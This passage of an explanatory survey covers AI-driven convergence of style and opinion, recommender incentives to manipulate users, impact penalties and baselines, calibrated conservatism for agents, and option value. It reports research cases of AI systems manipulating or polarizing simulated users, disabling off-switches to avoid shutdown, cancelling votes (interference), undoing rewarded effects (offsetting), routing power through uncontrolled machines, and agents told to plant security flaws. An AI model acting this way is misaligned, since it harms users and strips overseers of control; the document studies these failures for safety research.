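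Burtch then compared whole programs in two ways, by their literal wording and by an embedding that groups programs with the same approach even if their wording differs. After ChatGPT's release, wording became more similar, but approaches showed no significant change. Contestants who had competed before ChatGPT existed showed the same pattern, so an influx of new users doesn't explain it. The wording converged most in variable names and routine steps such as loading data, but the convergence did not extend to the choice of machine-learning algorithm.

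One of Burtch's results weakens the contrast. In contests where the share of AI-written submissions was ten percentage points higher, the average distance between programs was 0.017 lower for wording and 0.009 lower for approach. Approaches were therefore also more alike, though the difference was about half as large as for wording. Kaggle also rewards people for beating everyone else's solution, which most writing and politics do not.

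Burtch's explanation is that people keep the choices they care about and leave the rest to the model, so only those other choices converge. This fits the other experiments fairly well. Doshi and Hauser's writers took their premises from GPT-4 and their stories converged, whereas most of Contractor and Reyes's students used AI to understand a topic and their essays didn't converge. If the explanation is right, the political effect of AI depends on whether people ask it to word their opinions or to supply them. Someone with firm views on selective schools may ask only for a clearer letter to the council, but someone who has never thought about the question may ask what to think. Any election raises many questions that a voter has never thought about.

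Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, work out what happens to style when people use a model repeatedly. Suppose each writer has a preferred style r and moves a fraction λ of the way toward the model's style q. The writer eventually settles at

p = (1 − λ) × r + λ × q

The difference between any two writers therefore shrinks to 1 − λ of what it was. If λ is 0.3, 70% of the difference remains. Retraining the shared model on what people write changes q but not that percentage. Personalized models can preserve more variety, because each adapts partly to its user. The mathematics covers word choice and phrasing, and nobody has shown that opinions follow the same rule.

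### Effects on opinions

*Technohybridism* (Liapis and Panagopoulos, 2026) cites an experiment in which people wrote with a model that favoured one side of a debate. The model changed both the arguments they wrote and the attitudes they reported afterwards. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people discussed misinformation with an AI over a month. The rate at which they agreed with the AI rose from just over a fifth to 28.5%, while signs of independent thinking in their messages stayed at about 7%. Some of that agreement was probably learning, since the AI also reduced false beliefs.

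AI can also help people who disagree stay in contact. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025), participants in an online discussion could switch groups after each round, and some received suggested messages. One kind of suggestion kept communication positive in groups with mixed opinions. People who used more suggestions did not end up among more or less varied opinions than people who used fewer. According to the study, this suggests that the effect works through the whole network.

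### The reward for making people predictable

Stuart Russell, who had warned about omitted variables, later argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a recommender, the system that chooses what people see in a feed, does best when rewarded for clicks by changing users' preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict. This resembles the widget factory argument, with the user as the source of variance.

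Whether a system acts on this incentive depends on how it learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if enough training would lead the learner to act on it. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click isn't rewarded for changing the reader, because the benefit comes later.

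In a very small test of this, a program has to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so its best guess for both is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. A guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average squared error on the second number, but it lowers the next round's error by 1 if the first number has a variance of 1. Cheating therefore reduces the total error, but only after a delay.

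Programs trained the ordinary way kept guessing zero. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies side by side and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Although the scoring rule was the same, many of the programs learned to cheat, because the selection ran over a long enough period to reward the delayed benefit of cheating. A company that tries several recommenders and keeps the one with the most engagement a month later selects in a similar way, even if each recommender optimizes only for the next click.

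In Krueger and colleagues' simulated news feed, the same kind of selection made users' interests drift earlier, faster and further. A system can also gain by driving away users it predicts poorly, which makes its audience more predictable even if no individual changes. The researchers tried moving the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the small tests but not in the simulated feed. They add that any system trained on human feedback could have the same incentive, since it might improve its ratings by making people easier to please.

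Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues gave the problem a general form in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They measure a model's error on the data that people produce after the model is in use:

error(θ) = E over D(θ) of loss(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's settings, D(θ) for people's behaviour under those settings, and z for one observation of that behaviour. A developer who keeps retraining on the latest data, treating it as given, may settle on a model that fits the behaviour it produces. If the developer instead minimizes the whole expression, they may choose a model that is worse at predicting people's current behaviour, because using it makes people easier to predict.

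Two studies used simulations to test recommenders that plan ahead. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) found that a recommender learned to polarize simulated users by showing them political stories early on, which made its later recommendations succeed more reliably. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found that recommenders trained for long-run engagement could manipulate simulated users' preferences. Penalizing the recommenders for moving preferences outside a range the designers considered safe reduced this manipulation while still producing engagement.

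In all these simulations, the researchers decided how recommendations would change people. The results show that a learner can find and use such an influence if it exists, but not how strong it is in real readers. Field evidence doesn't settle that either. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* lists randomized trials and observational studies in which recommenders created echo chambers, and others that found the opposite, and notes that systematic reviews have not reached a firm conclusion. Even clear evidence of echo chambers would not confirm Russell's claim, because a recommender could narrow what people read as a side effect, without gaining anything from making them predictable.

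### A loop between models and their users

Language models learn from what people write and prefer, and people then learn from the models. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* examines whether this loop could entrench a false belief. In its mathematical model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown quantity, and each keeps making new, imperfect measurements. An AI combines their estimates and announces the result. Each person treats the announcement as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier estimate.

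With N − 1 people and one AI, the group settles on a false value if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Here λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each person's stated confidence, and λ₂ is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people and both weights at 0.2, the product of all three numbers is 4. Every trip around the loop multiplies existing confidence by about four, while new measurements add to it only at a steady rate, so early errors become impossible to correct. With 20 people the product is 0.8, so the confidence fed back shrinks with each trip and everyone eventually reaches the truth.

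The model leaves out conversation between people and any knowledge the AI gets from elsewhere. The threshold is also less alarming for large populations than it looks, because people usually trust each member of a large crowd less than each member of a small group. Opinions converge both above and below the threshold, but below it they converge on the truth, so a loss of diversity alone isn't enough to tell lock-in from learning.

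The study then replaced the equations with 100 simulated people who repeatedly consulted an authority. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, played both the people and the authority. The people's starting opinions came from a Reddit debating forum. On the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, they began in two camps, but after 200 rounds their opinions were close together. However, 100 copies of one model, each told how much to trust the authority, are likely to agree more readily than 100 real people.

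The diversity of concepts in real users' messages to ChatGPT dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower. The study presents this as the first real-world evidence for the loop. It also found that diversity rose over time in some cases, perhaps because people had discovered more uses for the models. A new version can attract different users with different tasks, so the timing of the drops is only weak evidence that anyone's beliefs had changed.

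### Telling a change of style from a change of belief

Liapis and Panagopoulos rank the possible changes from shallow to deep: words, then phrases and templates, then ways of framing and arguing, and finally the concepts people reason with. There is less evidence for the deeper changes. Researchers have estimated that language models processed at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts published in 2024, and one preprint reports that words typical of chatbots have become more common in unscripted speech. For framing and argument, the evidence comes mostly from single-session experiments. For concepts, Liapis and Panagopoulos found no evidence yet.

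To separate style from belief, a study would have to run for years and test people without AI. It should assign whole towns or schools rather than individuals, because people pick up phrases and opinions from their neighbours. Few people would now agree to go without AI for years, but researchers could randomly give some towns one shared model and others a mixture of models, or introduce a new assistant in different places at different times.

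Participants would write unaided at regular intervals to show whether their style had converged. To measure beliefs, researchers would ask them to choose between policies described in several wordings, and to make some choices with real consequences, such as how to divide a local budget. If their writing converged but their choices stayed as varied as before, only their style would have changed. If their choices also converged, and remained so months after they stopped using the assistant, their beliefs would have converged too.

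To help distinguish learning from conformity, researchers could ask questions with known answers and present strong new evidence against the popular view, since people who had learned something should still be able to change their minds. They could measure predictability separately by testing how well each person's answers from the first year predict their answers in the third. They could also test Russell's claim by comparing recommenders selected for the next click with those selected for engagement over several months. If the incentive matters outside simulations, people who use the second kind should become more predictable.

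## Impact measures: protecting the ability to reach other outcomes

Since designers can't list everything an AI system should leave alone, some researchers have tried penalizing an agent for making outcomes unreachable, whatever its goal is. They call this penalty an impact measure. With it, a robot carrying a box across a room would be penalized for breaking a vase in its path, even if nobody had mentioned vases, because the room could no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

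Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

r − β × d(now, baseline)

Here r is the reward for the task, d measures how far the present state is from a baseline, the state the world would otherwise be in, and β sets how heavily deviations are penalized. The formula uses a penalty instead of a ban because some tasks require irreversible acts. A ban on irreversible acts would stop a robot from making an omelette, but with a penalty for each one, it will break the eggs and still walk around the vase.

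### What the agent can still reach

A simple choice of d is the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. Let R(x; y) be the reachability of state y from state x:

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

N is the number of steps from x to y, and γ is a discount of at most 1. If γ is 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ is 1, R is the probability of ever reaching y. A penalty of 1 − R(now; baseline) discourages the agent from losing the ability to return to the baseline, but the penalty reaches its maximum at the first irreversible act, so an agent that has broken one vase gets no further penalty for breaking ninety-nine more.

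Relative reachability looks at every state instead of only the baseline:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(now; s), 0)

For each of the |S| possible states s, the agent compares how reachable s would be from the baseline with how reachable it is now. The penalty is the average loss of reachability across all states, with gains counted as zero. Suppose an AI could bring about any of the 1,024 lists of schools in the ten towns, and γ is 1. If it permanently locks in one town's system, half of the lists become unreachable and the penalty is 0.5. Locking in two towns' systems gives a penalty of 0.75, and locking in all ten gives 0.999.

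So the penalty grows with the damage, but very unevenly. The tenth town's residents lose as much as the first town's, but fixing the tenth town adds only 0.001 because just two lists were left by then. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting some states more than others, perhaps with weights learned from human feedback.

One test of relative reachability used a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, in which a box blocks the way to the goal. The agent can push the box into a corner, where it will stay forever, or take a slightly longer path and push it sideways. Both moves make the exact starting state unreachable, so the simple penalty treats them alike, and agents trained with that penalty pushed the box into the corner. Agents trained with relative reachability pushed it sideways.

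### What the agent can still achieve

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) protects the agent's ability to pursue other goals. In Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions besides the real one. For each function i, the agent learns Q_i(s, a), the most reward it could collect by taking action a in state s and then doing its best for i. The penalty compares this with the reward available after doing nothing, written ∅:

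Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

R is the reward for the real task, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Scale is usually the sum of the Q_i(s, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The following example has three auxiliary tasks.

| Choice | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Absolute change | Losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
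| Do nothing | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Action A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Action B | 12 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 0 |

The scale is 24, so AUP's penalty is 0.25λ for A and 0.17λ for B. Turner and colleagues penalize gains, even when an action like B makes every task easier, to discourage an agent from preventing its own shutdown. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the agent will be unable to achieve anything, so disabling the off switch raises its prospects on every task. A penalty on absolute change makes the agent lose reward for doing this, whereas a penalty only on losses does not. Gains across many tasks are also a sign of growing power, which the power-seeking theorems suggest is useful for most goals. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains as well as losses hinders useful changes more than penalizing only losses would.

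The auxiliary functions can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used thirty, and found that five were enough to prevent damage in a gridworld. They argue that breaking something changes how well the agent could achieve many goals at once, so an agent that preserves its ability to achieve a few arbitrary goals also tends to preserve its ability to achieve the one its designers failed to specify.

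Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, tested the method in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for building or removing certain cells, but disturbing the green patterns it was supposed to leave alone did not affect its score. Its only auxiliary reward was the output of a small network that had learned to compress views of the game into one number. In a task with randomly spreading cells, the AUP agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% as many side effects. In an easier task without such cells, it caused 28% as many and also earned more than the ordinary agent. The gains were smaller in the other two tasks. In one, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects, and in the other it caused 63% as many but earned less. When the researchers set λ too high, the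 agent stopped moving.

These experiments all concern physical damage. A shattered vase or a ruined pattern makes many random goals harder to reach, but a cancelled vote might barely affect what a robot can do with boxes and cells. Random auxiliary goals are therefore much less likely to protect people's ability to contest decisions than to prevent physical damage.

### Tasks that may come later

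Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that somebody may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. While the agent works, it imagines being given a new task, such as reaching a randomly chosen state, and earns an extra reward for being able to do it:

r_aux(s) = β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × V_i(s)

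F(i) is the probability of future task i. If the world contains no chance events, V_i(s) is γ^n, where n is the number of steps to task i's goal. D(s) is 1 once the current task is over and 1 − γ before then. An agent that has broken the vase gets no reward for any future task that needs the vase.

This reward also encourages the agent to save things that other people are about to use. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer. The agent took the dish off the belt, because eaten sushi is no use for future tasks. To prevent this, Krakovna and colleagues added an imaginary reference agent that has followed a default course, such as doing nothing, during the current task. Both agents then attempt the same future task, and the real one earns its reward only when both have arrived:

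V_i = γ^max(n, n′)

Here n′ is the number of steps the reference agent needs. If γ is 0.9 and n′ is 5, the real agent gets 0.59 whether it needs two steps or five, and 0.43 if it needs eight. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, the reward is zero whatever the real agent does, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without chance, following the default course is optimal for an agent with no other reward. In such a world, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

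The agent with a reference avoided both interference and side effects in every gridworld small enough for exact calculation. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. Adding the reference reduced interference with the sushi from 0.64 incidents per game to 0.05. In a puzzle with three boxes and three coins, the method reduced side effects from 3 per game to about 1. An agent whose extra reward was only for being able to return to the start did no better in this puzzle than an agent with no extra reward, because collecting a coin already made returning impossible.

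### A town about to vote

All three methods need a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters most when people are about to change something themselves. Suppose one of the ten towns will soon vote on whether to demolish its selective school and sell the land, which would be irreversible. The council uses an AI agent to run the buses, and the agent's objective includes an impact penalty.

With a starting-state baseline, the agent compares the town now with the town when the council switched the agent on. The school was standing then, so the agent is penalized for the demolition even though it didn't cause it. Under relative reachability with γ equal to 1, the demolition makes half of the 1,024 lists unreachable, and the penalty is 0.5β at every later step. If the vote looks likely to pass, the agent can avoid this penalty by cancelling the buses to the polling stations. This behaviour, which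 researchers call interference, keeps more outcomes reachable here by taking the choice among them away from the voters.

An inaction baseline compares the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. The vote would have taken place in that world too, so the agent gains nothing by blocking it. But suppose the council also rewards the agent for registering parents who are missing from the electoral roll, and their votes would save a school that would otherwise have been demolished. A penalty on absolute change penalizes the agent for the school's survival. Once it has collected its reward, it can return to the baseline by discarding the new voters' ballots. Undoing the effects of a rewarded action in this way is called offsetting. In the gridworld version, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then puts it back on the belt, where it breaks.

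A stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything that has already happened. The agent is penalized once for registering the parents. After that, the parents would vote even if the agent did nothing, so losing their ballots would bring a new penalty. The agent also has no reason to stop the vote.

| Baseline | What the agent compares the town with | Bad incentive |
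|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The town when the agent was new | Block the vote |
| Inaction | The town if the agent had never acted | Undo the effects of registering voters |
| Stepwise inaction | The town if the agent skips its latest action | Leave its own delayed mistakes uncorrected |

The last row concerns delayed effects. If the agent prints polling cards with the wrong date, it has to simulate what will follow if it does nothing more in order to notice the harm. Turner and colleagues show how much this matters with an off-switch that an agent can disable now or one step later. The penalty for disabling it now is 1 if the agent compares only the next moment, but 250 if the comparison follows inaction through to the shutdown, with their usual discount of 0.996.

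Even with such a simulation, the agent is penalized when it prints the cards. After that, the confusion is part of the default, so the agent has no reason to send corrected cards. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping and leaves it open, although the wind will then knock over a vase. For this reason, they recommended the inaction baseline in 2020, with a task reward that removes the incentive for bad offsetting. In the town, the council would reward the agent for each eligible parent who can vote on the day, instead of for each completed form.

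Turner and colleagues had favoured the stepwise version and tested the alternatives in five gridworlds. An agent with no penalty trapped a crate in a corner in one world and bumped into a person in another. Every version in the table below avoided both, but the versions differed in the other three worlds.

| Version | Leaves the off-switch alone | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Does not interfere |
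|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise baseline, absolute change | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, inaction baseline | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, losses only | No | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline, losses only | No | No | Yes |

The version in the top row had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. It disabled the off-switch when it didn't have the model.

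Nobody knows in advance how a real election will turn out, a difficulty these tests avoid. The proof that a reference agent removes the incentive to interfere covers only worlds without chance. Contestation requires an uncertain result, so the proof doesn't cover the votes where voters would need the protection. Suppose the vote is evenly balanced, and the agent simulates the reference agent's vote separately from the real one. If it leaves the real vote alone, the school survives in both worlds a quarter of the time. If it blocks the real vote, the school survives in both half the time, so the agent again gains by blocking. Giving both worlds the same chance events would solve this, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do that outside a simulator.

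### Protecting choice or protecting the present

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not as a standard of good performance. In politics, though, a default usually favours one side. Suppose the vote passes and the council tells the AI to organize the demolition. With a penalty weight of β, the AI incurs a penalty of 0.5β. If the vote had failed, it would have done nothing and incurred no penalty. So only voters who want change have to make the task reward large enough to offset the penalty. A better baseline removes the reason to block the vote but not this asymmetry.

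The asymmetry is worse where the present is already locked in. Impact measures can preserve openness where it exists, but they can't be relied on to create it. Suppose a law has frozen all ten towns' schools, and an AI could get it repealed. The number of reachable lists would rise from 1 to 1,024. A version of relative reachability that counts absolute change would penalize the repeal by 0.999, the same as imposing the freeze. A version that counts only losses wouldn't penalize the repeal, but it wouldn't give the AI a reason to pursue it either.

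Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) object in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that impact penalties also block changes people want. In their test, a robot is told only to go to a door, but a toy train will stop unless the robot replaces its battery. Robots with an impact penalty let the train stop because using up a battery is irreversible. Shah and colleagues' robot instead infers what the previous person in the room wanted from the state she left it in. Since one battery is gone and the train is running, it infers that she wants the train to run, and replaces the battery.

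This works well for one person's room. But a town's present state reflects who won earlier disputes as well as what people want. A robot that saw ten common schools might infer that everyone preferred them, although 45% of parents had voted against them. The method can also miss things people never needed to protect. In another of Shah and colleagues' tests, the robot broke a vase far from the person's usual path.

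Another advantage of measuring impact, according to Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023), is that people are likely to agree more about how big a change is than about whether it is good. For example, Gandhi and Hitler would both have called the invasion of Poland a major event. Naiff and Goel suggest that a cautious AI could treat an act as having a high impact if it has a high impact for anyone. Parents for and against demolishing a school would probably agree that it is a big step, so an AI could use this rule to recognize which decisions to leave to the voters. If it instead used the rule to minimize impact, anyone with something to lose from a reform could make the AI more reluctant to carry it out.

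### Whose options the agent counts

The measures described so far count what the agent itself can reach or achieve, so they could miss the harm when an AI keeps its own options open by taking over the town councils' powers. AUP discourages this by penalizing gains in the agent's abilities, but Naiff and Goel describe a loophole in which the agent builds a second machine that it doesn't control and lets that machine gain the power. Because the penalty covers only the first agent's abilities, the second machine's gains may add little to it. The agent could also avoid the penalty by persuading a person to act on its behalf.

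Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, count other people's prospects instead. When the agent's task ends in state s′, its reward for that step is

α1 × r + γ × α2 × Σ P(V) × V(s′)

Each V gives the value that someone else could get from the state the agent leaves behind, and P(V) is the probability that this V is the right one. The weights α1 and α2 set how much the agent's objective depends on its own task and on the value left for others.

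In a related experiment, two agents worked at the same time and needed the same key to a factory. With α2 at zero, the first agent kept the key, scoring −24 and leaving the other at −123. Returning the key would have lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the other's by 90, so the first agent returned it once α2 exceeded 1/90. When α2 exceeded 1, the first agent let the other go first, and their scores swapped from −25 and −33 to −33 and −25.

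Caring more about one person can make others worse off. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit, and the shortest path crosses a garden whose owner hates trespassers. An agent that cared a little about the owner walked around the garden. When it cared ten times as much, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced the third agent to take the long way too. Protecting one group's options can take options away from another, as in many disputes over schools.

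How the agent combines people's prospects also matters. Alamdari and colleagues had the agent leave a shared doll for several others to use. When it maximized their average value, it put the doll close to most of them. When it maximized the worst-off agent's value, it put the doll closer to the farthest agent. When it counted only losses compared with the start, it didn't move the doll, because that would have made one of them worse off.

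*Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) connects this work to the problem of serving people whose values differ. They argue that an AI need not conform to other people's preferences, but should support their welfare and their ability to act. One version of their reward takes the activities that others could still begin in the state the agent leaves behind, and adds up the probabilities that they would attempt each one. Designers could include calling a vote, standing for the council and appealing a refusal among these activities. An AI that cancelled elections would then lose reward even if it could itself still reach every list of schools.

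This comes closer to protecting contestation than a measure that counts only the agent's own options. However, an AI could keep every procedure on the list open while ensuring that none of them changed anything. The method also assumes that other agents follow fixed policies and that the AI has a realistic picture of what they value. Alamdari and colleagues don't say how to obtain that picture, or how to compare the scores of people who measure value on different scales.

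### Setting the price

Every method that penalizes impact needs a weight for the penalty, and a bad choice makes the agent useless or dangerous. Naiff and Goel describe the obvious procedure of starting with a very high weight and lowering it until the agent completes its task. This works only if some weight makes the agent both useful and safe, and if people can tell when they have lowered the weight too far, which may be hard because some harms might appear years later.

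Most research on unwanted changes by language-model agents still concerns testing, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). For example, one test replaces an agent's real tools with simulated ones to see what it would have done. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, bring the AUP penalty to such agents and let the weight adjust itself while the agent works. Several reviewers, which can be smaller models, score each action a and a cautious baseline action a₀. The agent then picks the action with the highest value of

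U(a) − λ_t × Σ |q_i(a) − q_i(a₀)|

U(a) is the agent's own rating of the action, and q_i(a) is reviewer i's score. After each choice, the weight changes by

λ_{t+1} = λ_t + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the choice caused a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate the operator will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. If η is 0.3 and α is 0.05, a violation raises the weight by 0.285 and a harmless choice lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless choices therefore cancel one violation, which keeps the violation rate near one in twenty. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run average loss cannot stay above α, even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces.

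The researchers tested this on 300 software problems. For each one, a coding agent wrote three patches. In about half the problems, the most thorough patch contained a security flaw that the researchers had told the agent to insert. The least thorough patch never contained an inserted flaw and served as the baseline. Ten smaller models, each of which saw only a few of the project's files, reviewed and scored the patches.

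| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but with a 5% target it solved only slightly more problems than the cautious baseline. The trade-off was milder in a text adventure game with moral choices. With a 10% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 10.9% and the reward fell from 54 to 49.

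Reviewers don't have to agree about what the agent should do, so the panel could include opposing political parties. But the penalty adds up how far each reviewer's rating of a plan is from their rating of doing nothing, and ignores whether the plan is rated better or worse. The sum is 6 whether two parties both rate a reform 3 points better than doing nothing or one rates it 3 points better and the other 3 points worse, so the penalty would be the same for a reform that everyone wants and one that divides the town.

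The guarantee also requires a harmless baseline action and someone to observe each violation, although Overman and Bayati show that it weakens only gradually if reports are noisy or late. It limits only the average rate of violations, so a target of 1% would allow one cancelled election in every hundred decisions. They acknowledge that this makes it poorly suited to rare catastrophes.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) restricts which actions an agent may choose instead of penalizing harmful ones. A learned measure scores each action from 0 to 1, with higher scores for less harm to other people, including harm from leaving too little time to help them later. The agent may choose only among actions that score at least 0.5 or, if there are none, among those with the highest score. It chooses between the permitted actions according to its own reward. Balogh shows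 that a fixed penalty can achieve the same result only if the agent's reward is bounded, since a large enough reward would otherwise outweigh the penalty.

In Balogh's simulated world, a thirsty person needs clean water within two steps, and the available water is poisoned. Waiting does no immediate harm but makes it impossible to help in time, so its grade falls from 1 to 0.2, and the agent has to replace the water. Agents with this protection caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes. But the simulation has only 27 kinds of situation, and Balogh fixed the definition of harm before training. Most people would agree that poisoned water is harmful, but parents who disagree about whether closing a selective school harms children would first have to decide whose definition the AI should use.

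## Option value: reasons to keep the future open

Impact measures penalize closing off options, but they don't establish why an unused option is valuable or how much anyone should give up to keep it. Economists have worked on both questions since the 1970s, mostly for decisions about forests and rivers. Their main answer is that an option is worth keeping while people may still learn whether they want it. Some philosophers think options are also valuable in themselves, and some AI researchers have proposed making people's options part of a machine's goal.

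### The value of waiting to learn

Suppose a government can turn a forest into farmland but can never turn it back. Developing the land now is worth 60. Preserving the forest is worth 100 if it contains plants that are useful in medicine and 0 if it doesn't, and the odds are even. In a simple cost–benefit analysis, clearing the forest is the better choice, because the average value of preserving it is only 50.

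Now suppose that a year of research would reveal what the forest is worth, and that developing the land a year late would cost 5. If the forest turns out to be worth 100, the government will keep it. Otherwise it will develop the land and get 55. Waiting is therefore worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 55 = 77.5

This is more than 60, so the government should wait. Arrow and Fisher made this kind of argument for preserving natural areas in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry published a similar one the same year. The argument works because clearing the forest is final, whereas a government that keeps it can still clear it later.

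Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the idea in a form that amounts to this:

quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

D is the value of developing the land after a year, P is the value of preserving it, and E is an average over what might turn out to be true. The first term is the value the government can expect if it chooses after the research, and the second is the value it can expect if it has to choose beforehand. In the example they are 77.5 and 55, so the quasi-option value is 22.5. It can never be negative, because the government can always ignore what it learns. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, unlike an older measure that economists had already named option value.

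The quasi-option value is only part of the comparison between waiting and developing now. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that it measures what learning is worth to someone who has already decided to wait. Analysts of business investments instead measure how much more waiting is worth than the best choice available today. Here, that difference is 77.5 − 60 = 17.5.

Small changes to the example remove the reason to wait. Developing now is worth 60 in every row of this table.

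| Change to the example | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | Wait |
| Everyone already knows that preservation is worth 40 | 55 | Develop now |
| Preservation is worth 30 or 50, at even odds | 55 | Develop now |
| The research has only a 20% chance of finding the answer | 59.5 | Develop now |
| A year's delay costs 50 instead of 5 | 55 | Develop now |

Research that could only show the forest to be worth 30 or 50 is useless, because the government would develop the land in either case. Waiting therefore has value only if people can resolve their doubt in time and the answer could change what they do. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in an OECD guide to cost–benefit analysis, also says that delay gains nothing if ignorance can't be resolved.

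Waiting can also do irreversible harm. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate change, where acting early may waste money that can't be recovered, while acting late allows irreversible warming. Similarly, if one of the ten towns postpones a decision on selection to study it, another year's eleven-year-olds go through the existing schools, and a later decision can't change the schooling they had. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that delay can mean losing the chance to act at all, and that reversibility is a matter of degree.

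The few attempts to measure these values have given different results about how much they matter. The OECD chapter describes research on forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to learn for another year was worth more than 75% of what they would pay for the improvement.

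### Not knowing what one will want

The government in the example is unsure about the forest. People can also be unsure about themselves. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. Someone who always picked the menu with the best single item would gain nothing from the other items. Kreps allowed for people who strictly prefer a combined menu to either of its parts, and showed that, under certain conditions, they behave as if they were uncertain about their own future tastes:

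V(M) = Σ p(t) × max U(x, t)

M is the menu, p(t) is the probability of having tastes t when it is time to choose, and the maximum runs over the items x on the menu. Suppose a mother doesn't know whether her young son will turn out to be academic. If he does, a selective school will be worth 10 to her and a common school 4. If he doesn't, they will be worth 2 and 8. If both outcomes are equally likely, a town with only one kind of school is worth 6 to her, whichever kind it is. A town with both is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 8 = 9.

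The case for openness applies to values as well as facts. A person who expects to change her mind about what matters has a reason to preserve ways of living that she doesn't now want. But this reason is only as strong as her doubt. For example, a mother who is certain that she will always prefer common schools has no such reason to preserve the other kind.

### Whether options matter when nobody uses them

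Many people think that being forced to take an option is worse than choosing the same option freely. If so, options have some value beyond their use, and a theory needs a way to compare menus of options by the freedom they offer. Pattanaik and Xu (1990) began a long dispute by showing that three plausible rules together leave only one way to rank menus, which is to count the items. The first rule is that any two menus with only one item offer equal freedom, since neither offers a choice. The second is that two items offer more freedom than one of them alone. The third is that adding the same new item to two menus doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

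Measuring freedom by counting options gives absurd results. A town that could paint its school doors in any of a thousand colours would have more freedom than one that could choose between selective and common schools. The economist Amartya Sen held that the value of the options matters too. *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice* (Gustafsson 2020) quotes an example in which someone who can already have a good car gains no real opportunity from the offer of a similar car with a defective gearbox.

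*Notes on Effective Freedom* connects these positions by considering which preferences a person might turn out to have. If only one set of preferences is possible, the unchosen items on a menu are worth nothing. Under other assumptions about what is possible, every item is worth the same, and valuing a menu again means counting its items. Much of the dispute is therefore about how wide a range of values to take seriously, and people disagree about the same thing when they ask which ways of life an AI system should protect.

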